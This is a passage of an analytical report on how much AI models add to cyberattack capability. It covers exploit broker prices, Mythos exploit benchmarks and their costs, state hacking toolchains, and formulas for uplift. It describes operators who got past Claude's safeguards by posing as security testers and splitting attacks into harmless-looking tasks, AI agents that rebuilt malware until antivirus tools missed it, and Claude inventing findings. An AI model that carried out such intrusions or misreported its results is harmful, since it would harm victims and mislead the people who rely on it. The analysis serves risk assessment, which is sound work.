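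Published lists can also understate prices. A research firm told Ablon and Bogart (2017), for their RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that it charged three to five times the prices listed by Zerodium, a leading broker at the time. According to the anonymous compilation, however, brokers usually pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. Both could be true if the firm's figure is what its customers paid and the compilation's is what researchers received.

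Leaked emails from the surveillance company Hacking Team show the terms on which it bought exploits a decade ago. It bought three exploits for Adobe's Flash software for $39,000 to $45,000 each on non-exclusive terms, so the seller could sell them again. It paid $95,000 for an exclusive Windows exploit of the type in the table's third row. It paid for at least two of the Flash exploits in instalments over several months, which presumably limited its loss if Adobe patched the flaw early.

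Some exploit brokers restrict who can buy from them, even among buyers who can pay. Netragard sold only to selected clients in the United States and required researchers to identify themselves. Operation Zero said that its end user was a country outside NATO (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). A government that one broker refuses may therefore find another willing to sell to it, but a private criminal may find none.

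Governments can also hire a spyware company to use zero-days they don't own. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. They could attribute 42 to a type of actor. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* attributes 18 of these to spyware companies and 15 to state espionage groups, which leaves nine for financially motivated groups. SecurityWeek notes that three of the spyware attributions and three of the state attributions are only likely, so the spyware companies' lead is small. The other 48 zero-days have no attribution, and the count leaves out undetected attacks.

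### How long a zero-day lasts

Zero-days in the RAND study lasted 6.9 years on average before the public learned of them. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted a decade or more and another quarter less than 18 months. Severe flaws did not become public sooner than minor ones, so a buyer could not use a flaw's severity to predict how long an exploit would last.

These figures are nine years old and a poor guide to widely used exploits. In 2025 an extortion campaign under the CL0P name exploited flaws in Oracle's business software against many organisations. Charrier and colleagues date the zero-day attacks to 9 August at the latest, with suspicious activity from 10 July. The attackers sent their extortion emails in late September. A patch came within weeks of the August attacks. A criminal who attacks hundreds of companies may have only weeks to use an exploit that a spy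 with a few targets could hope to keep for years.

Ablon and Bogart found that researchers took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit once they had a usable vulnerability. Most of an exploit's price came from its value to buyers and its scarcity rather than from this labour. A model that does the work more cheaply will therefore lower the price only if it also makes exploits less scarce.

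### What AI models found in 2026

In 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* found that AI had exploited software mainly in research demonstrations, with few public reports of real use. Published capabilities rose sharply over the next year. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. In the clearest public case, Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of a server. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request, and Anthropic didn't publish the cost.

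Anthropic's Mythos model improved on the earlier Opus 4.6 more at exploiting software flaws than at finding them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. It still failed on some hard targets. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, it had not exploited any of the flaws remotely, although it wrote several exploits for someone who already had an account on the machine.

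Mythos's scores on two tests built by outside researchers support the general result. On ExploitBench, led from Carnegie Mellon University, Mythos gained full control of Chrome's code engine for 21 of 41 known flaws. On ExploitGym, a larger test from four research institutions, it exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Some of ExploitGym's tasks were easier than real attacks because the researchers had switched off security protections. The evidence is only partly independent because Anthropic ran the Mythos trials on both tests itself, though the ExploitBench researchers verified the results on theirs.

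Xiao and colleagues tested models on n-days by giving them recently released security patches and asking them to work backwards to an exploit. Mythos produced crashes for 18 of 21 Windows flaws and full control for eight. It also wrote exploits for eight of 18 Firefox flaws, but these attacked one component of the browser running on its own. An attacker would need further exploits to take over a victim's computer.

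### What the published costs include

Anthropic has published several costs for Mythos, all in API charges, which are the fees that customers pay for using a model.

| Result | Published cost | Failed runs | Expert checking | Dependable exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 runs searching OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system | Under $20,000 | Included | Not included | No: the best finding crashes a machine |
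| Several hundred runs searching FFmpeg, a video program | About $10,000 | Included | Not stated | No: Anthropic thinks its main example would be hard to exploit |
| One Linux n-day exploit | Under $1,000 | Not stated | Not included | Works, but needs a setting that most well-protected machines disable |
| 18 Windows n-day crashes | About $2,200 | Not stated | Automated checks only | No |
| Eight Windows n-day exploits | $15,700 | Not stated | Automated checks only | Worked again on a fresh machine, but not tested in real networks |

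The $20,000 OpenBSD figure is the most informative because it covers the whole search. The single run that found the main flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings. Dividing $20,000 by all the findings would give a low cost per finding, but would treat minor flaws as equal to a serious one.

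Human checking could add a lot to the cost. Anthropic hired security contractors to review the reports before sending them to software makers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed reports, so a criminal could probably skip much of this work and accept some wasted effort. Exploits need more careful checking. Carlini and colleagues spent several days verifying and writing up two Linux exploits, including the one that cost under $1,000.

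The Windows figure works out to about $2,000 per successful exploit. Xiao and colleagues ran three trials for each flaw but don't say whether the $15,700 includes failed trials. If it covers only the successes, the true cost per exploit is higher. Xiao and colleagues also leave out the rest of an attack, such as finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

Later models may do better, but their developers have published little about cost. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical threshold, which covers developing zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives no cost per exploit.

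### Comparing computing costs with broker prices

Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a Windows exploit that uses a secret flaw every Windows user still has. Mythos's $2,000 Windows exploits were of the same type, but they used flaws that Microsoft had already patched. No broker would pay $100,000 for one of them, because they lose value with every computer that installs the update. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI has cut the price of an exploit by 98%.

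The cost of a developer's labour is a fairer comparison than the broker's price. Suppose an exploit developer costs $1,000 a day and needs the 22 days that Ablon and Bogart found. The labour would cost $22,000, which is 11 times the $2,000 cost of computing, rather than the 50 times that the broker's offer suggests. This comparison is still rough, because the RAND exploits were for zero-days, whereas a patch gives the developer a head start.

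A broker's price also covers risks that the published computing costs leave out. Researchers have to recover the cost of all the searches that found nothing, and brokers have to find customers and replace exploits that stop working. People who pay for computing take on those risks themselves and get an exploit only if the search succeeds, whereas a broker's customers know what they are buying before they pay.

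A published cost applies only to people who can use the model. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected companies and open-source developers. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models of similar ability would become widely available within six to 12 months. Axios reported in June that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level, but it gave no results for them. A model that is good at finding flaws can still be poor at exploiting them, as the Firefox experiment shows.

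### Which attackers gain

AI mainly saves time for an attacker who relies on free n-day code. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed took two weeks. If a model can build a comparable exploit in hours, the attacker can use it for most of those two weeks, while many targets are still unpatched. AI can also give him exploits that nobody has published. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, yet Mythos produced crashes for 13 of those 14 and full control for one. AI adds almost nothing when an old flaw already has reliable free code. Price still matters for an OC1 operation, whose entire budget is half the price of a $2,000 exploit.

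An attacker who can't afford zero-days could gain more from AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. A professional hacker working alone at OC2 has up to $10,000, a tenth of Crowdfense's offer for a firewall exploit. The OpenBSD search cost up to twice that budget and didn't produce an exploit that gives control. He would do better to search software that is less carefully protected, and the FreeBSD result suggests that he could sometimes succeed. Large ransomware groups at OC3 have up to $1 million for an operation, and some already use zero-days, according to Google's count.

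If a broker refuses to sell to an attacker, its price is irrelevant. If he has no other supplier, a model that develops a zero-day gives him an exploit he could not otherwise get, so the whole exploit counts as uplift. This is the largest gain of the four, but AI companies may refuse him too, so he benefits only if he can get around their safeguards or run an open model that is good enough at exploitation. If another broker or a spyware company would serve him, the uplift is only the difference in cost, speed and quality.

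A state that already buys zero-days gains least from any single exploit. At OC4, a $100,000 exploit costs 1% of the budget for one operation, and the state's own hackers may already have something similar. The state could still gain from having more exploits, because it could replace them as fast as defenders discover them and use them on less important targets. It may also lose some of the exploits it already has. Ablon and Bogart expected most privately held zero-days to be old, and Mythos found flaws that had survived for 16, 17 and 27 years. If defenders use such a model first and patch what it finds, exploits that a state expected to keep for years can stop working within weeks.

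## The tools that state hacking programmes already have

Government hackers need exploits to break into computers, malware to control them, servers that hide where the attacks come from, and people who can operate these tools. A programme's state toolchain consists of all of these, plus its suppliers and procedures. Some governments have built theirs over decades and others buy most of what they use, so an AI model that adds little to one programme could greatly improve another.

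### Custom malware

Antivirus companies learn to recognise malware that many attackers use, which is one reason intelligence agencies write their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists the custom tools of a Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006. The tools include two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, a program that steals passwords from browsers, a phishing platform that imitates government organisations, and a console for managing hijacked accounts. Public reports link the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers Google calls APT29 and attributes to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

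Agencies often save custom malware for chosen victims, because each use gives defenders a chance to find it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) describes how Turla, a group it links to Russia's Federal Security Service, did this in 2022. Computers infected years earlier with Andromeda, a common criminal program, were still sending requests to web domains that its operators had let expire. Turla re-registered those domains, checked which computers connected, and installed its own malware only on selected machines in Ukraine. In 2024 the same hackers probably did something similar with Amadey, which criminals mostly use to install cryptocurrency miners. Microsoft, which calls the group Secret Blizzard, couldn't tell whether the group had paid for Amadey as a service or broken into the criminals' control panels.

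Teams can also share tools, so one team's baseline can include other teams' work. Anthropic found this in GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who were probably based in Changsha. One part of the operation developed exploits for several families of network and security appliances, and another tried to break into the same kinds of appliances at government organisations. Both used AI, but programmes can divide the work this way without it. States can also reuse each other's code after a leak, such as the Shadow Brokers' release of US government tools.

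### Contractors

A government that can't write its own tools can pay a company for them. In February 2024, someone published internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese security company that works for the state. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV), found 22 products priced from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan, or roughly €3,500 to €103,000. Customers could buy them singly, in sets or on a one-year licence. One platform created phishing links for breaking into Microsoft email accounts and supposedly got around two-factor authentication. Another automated much of the work of testing and breaking into systems, and BfV thinks people without much technical skill could have operated it.

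Assessments of i-Soon's products differ. BfV calls them potent, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the leak revealed no especially novel or powerful tools. HarfangLab, a security company, concludes that i-Soon exaggerated its ability to influence debate on social media. These judgements are compatible if the tools worked but offered nothing that a leading programme lacked. A police department with no hackers could still gain a lot from them.

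Customers could also buy the stolen information itself. According to US charges announced by the Justice Department (2025), which have not been proved in court, i-Soon billed China's policing and state security ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 of their bureaus. It allegedly carried out some break-ins on commission and others on its own initiative, looking for a buyer afterwards. The company is also accused of teaching police employees to hack.

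A bureau that can buy access to a dissident's inbox for $10,000 doesn't need an AI model to read the dissident's email. With a model, though, it could get the email more cheaply or sooner, or avoid telling a contractor the target's name. An inbox costs far more than the $439 average for access sold to criminals, probably in part because governments often want a particular person's messages, while brokers sell access to whatever they have managed to get into.

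China has many such suppliers. Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne told KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) that the government's choice of targets drives a competitive market of independent contractors. Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) finds that small Chinese firms, unlike Western ones, often sell everything from reconnaissance tools to hacking for hire. One small company may therefore be able to supply a Chinese agency with a complete operation that a Western agency has to assemble from several companies.

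### Spyware and second-hand exploits

Commercial spyware companies sell governments tools for breaking into phones and reading what is on them. A state that can't get a vendor's current product may be able to get an older one. Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones, contained 23 exploits arranged in five full chains. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that Google's researchers saw a surveillance company's customer using it in February 2025. By July, suspected Russian spies had placed it on Ukrainian websites, and by December, criminals were spreading it through fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites.

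Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't know how Coruna passed from one group to the next, but thinks its spread suggests an active market. The security company iVerify calls the kit nation-state grade, according to SecurityWeek. It worked on versions of Apple's software released between September 2019 and December 2023, and by 2025 Apple had fixed most and possibly all of the flaws it used. A state with Coruna could break into the phone of someone who rarely installed updates, but would need a newer tool for an official who installed them promptly. An AI model that finds a way into up-to-date phones therefore adds far more to this baseline than one that only helps the state attack outdated ones.

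### Relay servers and criminal goods

Spies route their attacks through other people's computers so that victims can't easily trace them. i-Soon sold an anonymisation service for this purpose, with a minimum licence of one year. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Secret Blizzard controlled some of its malware through servers belonging to another hacking group, Storm-0156. Some of these servers held data that Storm-0156 had stolen in Afghanistan and India. An AI model can help attackers rent and configure new servers, as GTG-20006 did, but new servers don't give attackers another group's identity or the files it has stolen.

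States also buy from the criminal markets described above. Google says Russian espionage groups have used more free and criminal tools since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they have limited resources and many operations to run. It calls this a "low-equity" approach. If defenders discover a tool that thousands of criminals also use, the group doesn't have to pay to develop a replacement, and investigators have a harder time telling who was behind the attack. Ben Read of Google told The Record that criminal capabilities can be cheaper and more deniable than those a state develops itself.

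APT44, a group run by Russian military intelligence, used the criminal infostealer Rhadamanthys against victims in Ukraine and Poland in 2022 and 2023, and rented servers from a supplier who advertises to criminals. A suspected Iranian group has also used Rhadamanthys. APT29 seems to have used stolen logins in a 2021 campaign against European organisations. It used a session token to get into one victim's Microsoft 365 accounts, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that an infostealer had infected some of the victim's computers shortly before the token was created.

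A capable programme can still use criminal tools. In 2015, APT44 disrupted Ukraine's power grid with a modified version of BlackEnergy, a program whose later versions criminals sold to each other. The group understood its target well enough to cause a blackout, and that knowledge mattered more than the malware. An evaluator who looks only at a programme's cheap tools may badly underestimate what it could do without AI.

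### Three programmes compared

The table compares three simplified programmes. Each would use an AI model differently because each runs short of different things.

| Programme | What it has without AI | What it lacks | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading programme | Its own malware and undisclosed exploits, contractors, long-standing access to foreign networks | Enough skilled operators for every target, and good tools that it can afford to expose | More operations at once, and quicker repair of malware that defenders have detected |
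| A middling state that buys spyware or contractors' services | Finished products, stolen data and some training | Its own exploits, people who can adapt a product, and control over its suppliers | A way to do some of the suppliers' work itself |
| A state that relies on commodity tools | Public security-testing tools, criminal malware and bought logins | Money, new exploits, skilled operators and detailed knowledge of well-defended targets | Better use of known flaws, and possibly its first exploits for unknown ones |

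Money alone would not quickly fix the commodity-tool state's shortages. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly adapt other people's techniques, so a state that buys only from criminal markets gets new techniques late. It would also still need people to operate whatever it bought. A middling state has money, but a vendor can refuse to renew its licence, and a product built for phones doesn't help it enter a ministry's network.

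Knowledge of targets takes years to build, and a model can supply only some of it. GTG-20006 used AI to compile lists of phishing targets from public sources. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It combined stolen guest records with data from guests' devices to choose further targets, including people connected with Ukraine. A programme that already has such records, or agents inside a ministry, has an advantage over one that has only a chatbot and a search engine.

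One country can also appear in more than one row. Russia's agencies have custom malware and also buy criminal malware. In China, a provincial police bureau may depend on i-Soon while another government unit develops its own exploits. An evaluator therefore has to specify the agency and the operation as well as the country.

AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, and the increases weren't consistently larger for either weak or strong attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the result is a reason not to assume that capable states gain least from AI.

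### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of suspected state hackers using AI. In September 2025, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, its name for a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

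The operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, then used their own program to split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Several copies of Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. An operator reviewed the findings and decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence agency. It also kept records of each attack. The group apparently passed some of its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

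In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign.

The group mostly used tools that anyone could download, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. The software it built itself mainly connected these tools to Claude. AI therefore complemented the existing tools and replaced some of the people who would normally operate them.

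### What more staff could have done

The natural baseline for GTG-1002 is the same group with the same tools and more people. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many people the group would have needed, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose each of the 30 targets took Claude the full four hours in the first example, and five successful break-ins each took the full six hours in the second. That makes 150 hours of AI work. If people were ten times slower, they would need 1,500 hours, or just under four weeks for ten people working 40 hours a week. The calculation leaves out other parts of the attacks, such as moving between machines, and the tenfold figure is a guess. Even so, the result is well within the capacity of an OC3 operation, which has ten experienced professionals for several months.

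A state-sponsored group could probably have found ten people, though perhaps not at short notice. If they were available, AI saved their wages and several weeks of their time. If all the group's skilled operators were busy with more important targets, this campaign might not have happened without AI, and all of its harm would count as uplift. Anthropic's account does not show which was the case.

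The share of work done by AI doesn't measure uplift either, because it includes requests that led nowhere. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, it therefore doesn't follow that each operator achieved five to ten times as much.

Using a commercial model also let Anthropic see what the group asked Claude to do. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities. Ten people using the same public tools on their own computers would not have left these records with an American company, so a state that cares more about secrecy than speed could reasonably prefer to use more staff.

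### How strong the GTG-1002 evidence is

Critics have objected to the campaign's low success rate. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about 17% of its targets. But Anthropic gives no success rate for the same group without AI, and the targets were probably harder to break into than an average company, so the rate can't show whether AI increased or reduced the number of networks the group broke into.

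Another criticism, made in the online article *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, is that Anthropic released no malware fingerprints, domain names, internet addresses or logs. Security companies usually publish such details so that defenders can search for the same attackers and other researchers can check the claims. Malware fingerprints would have been less useful than usual because the group relied on public tools, but addresses and logs could have helped outsiders test the claim that a state was responsible. Anthropic's 2026 report includes technical indicators for several of its cases.

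The missing evidence weakens some of Anthropic's claims more than others. The company could see the group's requests, so it was well placed to measure how much Claude did. It knew less about what the operators did elsewhere and about what they would have done without Claude, which matters most for measuring uplift.

### New abilities, saved labour and replaceable tools

A programme gains a new ability when AI lets it do something it couldn't have done with its existing tools and any staff it could realistically have hired. If AI only lets fewer people do familiar work, it saves labour. This can still cause a lot of harm, because a state that can attack 30 organisations with the staff it once needed for five will probably attack more organisations. An evaluator should record this as more attempts, not as a higher chance of success against each target.

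AI can also preserve a programme's valuable tools. An operator who can get into a network with AI and public software doesn't have to use a secret exploit that defenders might discover. AI can also reduce the work of replacing a tool after discovery. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

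In an invented example, a programme's developers spend $50,000 rebuilding a piece of malware each time defenders detect it, which happens once in every five operations. Detection then costs an average of $10,000 per operation. If AI does the rebuilding for $1,000, the average falls to $200. The programme can then afford to use its custom malware on less important targets, though it still can't enter any network that it couldn't enter before. Criminal malware already gives states a similar benefit, since they lose little when defenders find it, so AI rebuilding adds less when criminal malware would have worked just as well.

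Defenders can detect attackers by their behaviour as well as by the form of their software, so rebuilding the malware may not be enough to avoid detection. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can "at least in theory" outpace traditional detection.

GTG-10007 comes closer to showing a new ability. Its AI system examined the software in network appliances, proposed flaws, and wrote and tested exploits on copies in a laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates, which suggests that AI did work they would have struggled to do alone. But one of them was not a novice, since he had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage without naming a government behind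 it. If a state did receive these exploits, its baseline would also include whatever it could have bought from professional contractors.

Anthropic draws the much broader conclusion from its 2026 cases that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals, and that intent is now the main difference between them. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, it also claims that orchestration rather than technical skill now separates high-risk from low-risk users. The 2026 cases do show individuals attacking many victims at once, which used to take a team.

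They are much weaker evidence about the most capable states. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, so individuals caught up with states mainly at ordinary hacking. The company also chose its most notable cases, and it can only see people who use its models. A leading programme might keep its best exploits away from commercial AI services, so Anthropic would never learn how they compare. None of the hacking cases involved Mythos, the model that had done so well at writing exploits, so they don't show what a state could gain from a model like it.

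### What classified inventories leave unknown

No government publishes a list of its exploits, and outsiders usually learn of a state's tools when defenders catch them, prosecutors describe them or someone leaks them. This evidence overrepresents tools that failed and tools that their owners could lose without much harm, and the best secret tools are the least likely to appear in it. An OC5 operation is especially hard to model, because by definition it has expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

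Public risk models, such as those of Murray and colleagues, have to rely largely on the public record. If that record leaves out a state's best exploits, the baseline will be too weak and will make AI look more useful than it is. An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that a state has a secret exploit for every target, or that its officials would approve using one on a minor target.

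Suppose an AI model would give a state a 40% chance of getting into a ministry's network. If the state's existing tools give it a 10% chance, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If the state secretly holds an exploit that gives it a 35% chance, the uplift is only 5 points. An evaluator who doesn't know what exploits the state holds can't tell which figure is right, and should publish both with the assumption behind each.

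## How the uplift estimate changes when tools can be bought

Purchases from cybercrime services can lower an uplift estimate, just as a state's secret exploit can. They can also raise it if they solve a problem that was keeping the attacker from making full use of the model.

### The formulas

Let H be the harm expected from an attacker, A the AI system, and M the market, meaning everything he could buy or rent from other criminals. H(none) is the expected harm when he has neither. The two estimates of uplift are:

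- Uplift over the unaided baseline = H(A) − H(none)
- Uplift over the market baseline = H(A and M) − H(M)

M stands for the opportunity to buy, whether or not the attacker buys anything. If no seller will deal with him, he gains nothing from M, so both formulas produce the same number.

One easy mistake is to calculate H(A) − H(M), which compares an attacker who has only the AI system with one who has only the market. This difference shows which is more useful on its own, but it doesn't measure how much harm a model's release would add, because attackers can still use the market after the release.

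### A worked example

In this invented example, an attacker must get into a company's network, take control of enough of it, and run a program that encrypts the files. Each figure is his chance of completing a stage once he has completed the earlier ones. When he has both AI and the market, he uses whichever works better at each stage. Every successful attack does the same damage, so the chances of success are enough to compare the cases.

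| What the attacker has | Access | Network intrusion | Payload | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| AI alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| Market alone | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.090 |
| AI and market | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.271 |

For people who buy nothing (the unaided baseline), AI makes success 36 times as likely and raises its probability by 0.070, which is 70 extra successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. For people who buy tools (the market baseline), AI makes success only three times as likely but raises its probability by 0.181, or about 180 extra successful attacks per 1,000 attempts.

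Both results are correct. The figure of 36 is the product of AI's improvements at the three stages (3 × 3 × 4). A buyer already has better access and a better payload than AI could provide, so only the threefold improvement in network intrusion is left. But that improvement triples a 0.090 chance of success, whereas an unaided attacker starts from 0.002. The absolute gain matters more for estimating harm because each additional successful attack harms someone.

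AI triples the chance of success for anyone who can also buy tools, from 0.090 to 0.271. Comparing AI alone (0.072) with the market alone (0.090) would hide this increase and could wrongly suggest that the model adds no risk. That comparison is more useful to the police. Shutting down the whole market would cut the chance of success by 98% without AI (from 0.090 to 0.002), but by 73% with AI available (from 0.271 to 0.072).

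Assuming that the attacker picks one method per stage makes little difference. Murray and colleagues distinguish stages where an attacker can choose only one method from stages where he can try several and needs only one to work. If the attacker could try both a bought login and an AI-assisted break-in, and their failures were independent, his chance of access would rise from 0.95 to 0.965. The same change at the payload stage would bring the whole attack's chance of success to about 0.287.

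### Testing for substitutes and complements

AI and purchases are complements if each adds more when the attacker has the other, and substitutes if each adds less. To test this, subtract the unaided uplift from the market uplift:

Interaction = [H(A and M) − H(M)] − [H(A) − H(none)]

A positive result means AI and the market are complements, and a negative one means they are substitutes. In the example the result is 0.181 − 0.070, or about 0.11, so they are complements for the attack as a whole, even though they are substitutes at two of its three stages. Nobody in the example sells help with network intrusion, which is where a buyer most needs it.

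AI also makes the market's goods more valuable to attackers. If each success pays the attacker $50,000, the goods are worth about $4,400 per attempt to someone without AI and $9,900 to someone with it. AI could therefore increase demand for stolen logins and rented ransomware, whereas people who think of AI as a competitor to criminal suppliers would expect demand to fall.

An evaluator has to apply the test to differences rather than ratios, because the fall in the ratio from 36 to three would make the same goods look like substitutes.

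### How the gain can nearly vanish

If a specialist offers to do the network intrusion for hire, the market's chance of success at that stage rises from 0.1 to 0.29. With the other figures unchanged, the overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.29 × 0.95, or 0.262, with the market alone and still 0.271 with AI added. The gain from adding AI falls from 0.181 to 0.009, and the interaction becomes negative.

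The AI model is the same, so a trial comparing its users with unaided people would still show that it made success 36 times as likely. The trial would give that result whether the model added 180 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts or only nine.

A model can also add little because it helps at a stage that was never the main difficulty. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, examined two sets of figures and found no surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, even though language models write fluent phishing emails cheaply. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. If losing free domains reduced phishing that much, writing the emails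 was probably not what limited it.

Other figures show the opposite trend. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* cites studies in which social engineering rose by 135% and voice phishing by 260% after people adopted ChatGPT. The two sets of figures cover different kinds of fraud, and neither separates the effect of AI from other causes. Scammers may not even want fluent writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately send suspicious emails so that only the most gullible people reply.

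### The price limit

If an attacker would have bought a product anyway, and an AI model can now give him exactly the same thing, his attack succeeds as often as before and does the same damage. He gains only the money and trouble he saves. Let p be the price, b the other expense, trouble and risk of buying, and c the expense, trouble and risk of getting the product from the model, including the risk that the AI company notices him, all measured in money. He saves p + b − c, or nothing if c is higher than p + b, because he then keeps buying. Since c can't be negative, he never saves more than p + b.

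The risks of buying can matter as much as the price. In a hypothetical case, a stolen login costs $450 and takes $50 worth of time to find. The attacker also thinks buying it adds a 1% chance of an arrest he would pay $20,000 to avoid, which adds $200. Buying therefore costs him $700 in total, which is the most AI can save him. If he can get a login with AI for $100, he saves $600.

Evaluators can overestimate how much AI saves attackers if they ignore tools that attackers can buy. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in the resources needed for stages of an attack that used to be demanding. It proposes measuring the time, effort and knowledge each stage requires, and how easily an attacker can repeat it, across a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation. One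 of its measures compares the time a task takes with AI to the time it takes a person or a non-AI tool. Which of those two is used as the baseline can greatly change the estimated savings. If doing a stage by hand costs $20,000 but a seller provides the same result for $700, a model that does it for $100 saves $600 rather than $19,900.

The price limit applies only to attackers who would otherwise have bought access. If someone would not pay $700 for a login but carries out the attack because AI lowers his cost to $100, all of the harm counts as uplift, and the victim may lose far more than $700.

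### When the price limit fails

The limit assumes that attackers can buy as much as they want at the going price. If brokers can offer access to only 40 suitable networks and 100 attackers each want one, 60 will go without. Some of those 60 may have had the money, because sellers often choose buyers they trust over the highest bidder. For them, the uplift from an AI model that provides the same access is the full difference that access makes to the attack.

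A workshop that Murray and colleagues held for cybersecurity experts gives some evidence of such scarcity. According to their summary, the top eight access brokers post 80% of all listings, and ransomware operators buy access themselves and assign the better-defended targets to their better affiliates. The summary gives no source for the 80% figure, but if it is roughly right, arresting a few brokers could create a shortage that current prices don't reflect.

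Other attackers can't buy these services because sellers exclude them. Some of the workshop's experts thought the hardest barrier for a would-be ransomware affiliate was getting an operator to accept them, not technical skill, and mentioned that LockBit had asked for a one-bitcoin deposit. (Its later low-tier programme cost far less.) Others thought newcomers could do without an operator by reusing old ransomware code. The objection to this was that victims are more likely to pay a group whose name they recognise. An AI model can help an excluded attacker adapt the code but can't provide LockBit's reputation, so the uplift is large for the software and small for the extortion.

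A bought tool is also a poor substitute if defenders recognise it. Hughes and colleagues explain that when cybercriminals reuse materials, they leave patterns that security software can search for, and that generative AI can vary those materials. Suppose, in the worked example, that antivirus companies learn to detect the rented ransomware and its chance of working falls from 0.95 to 0.4, while AI can still provide a payload with a 0.8 chance of working. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.038 with the market alone and 0.228 with AI and the market together. AI now makes success six times as likely, rather than three times, although better detection has lowered the attacker's chances in both cases. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that research on disguising malware with AI may also improve detection, which could reduce this gain.

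At scale, a small saving per attack can lead to much more harm, even though the limit on what AI saves per attack still holds. An attacker who spends $6,000 on each attack, mostly on labour, and saves $600 of it can afford 11% more attacks on the same budget. If the attacks are automated and cost $750 each, the same $600 saving lets the attacker afford five times as many.

AI also benefits large operations more than small ones because much of its cost can come at the start. If a criminal has to spend $5,000 setting up an AI system that then produces logins for $50 each, buying logins at $700 each is cheaper unless he needs at least eight. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an analysis of automated phishing that found a fairly large initial cost but a likely profit in many cases, especially for organisations that target many people.

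### From one attack to a year of attacks

The chance of success is only one of the four factors that Murray and colleagues use:

Annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The next table extends the invented example to a year. It assumes that AI attracts 100 more attackers and lets each attacker make eight attempts instead of five.

| Case | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Annual harm |
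|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market baseline | 200 | 5 | 0.090 | $100,000 | $9.0 million |
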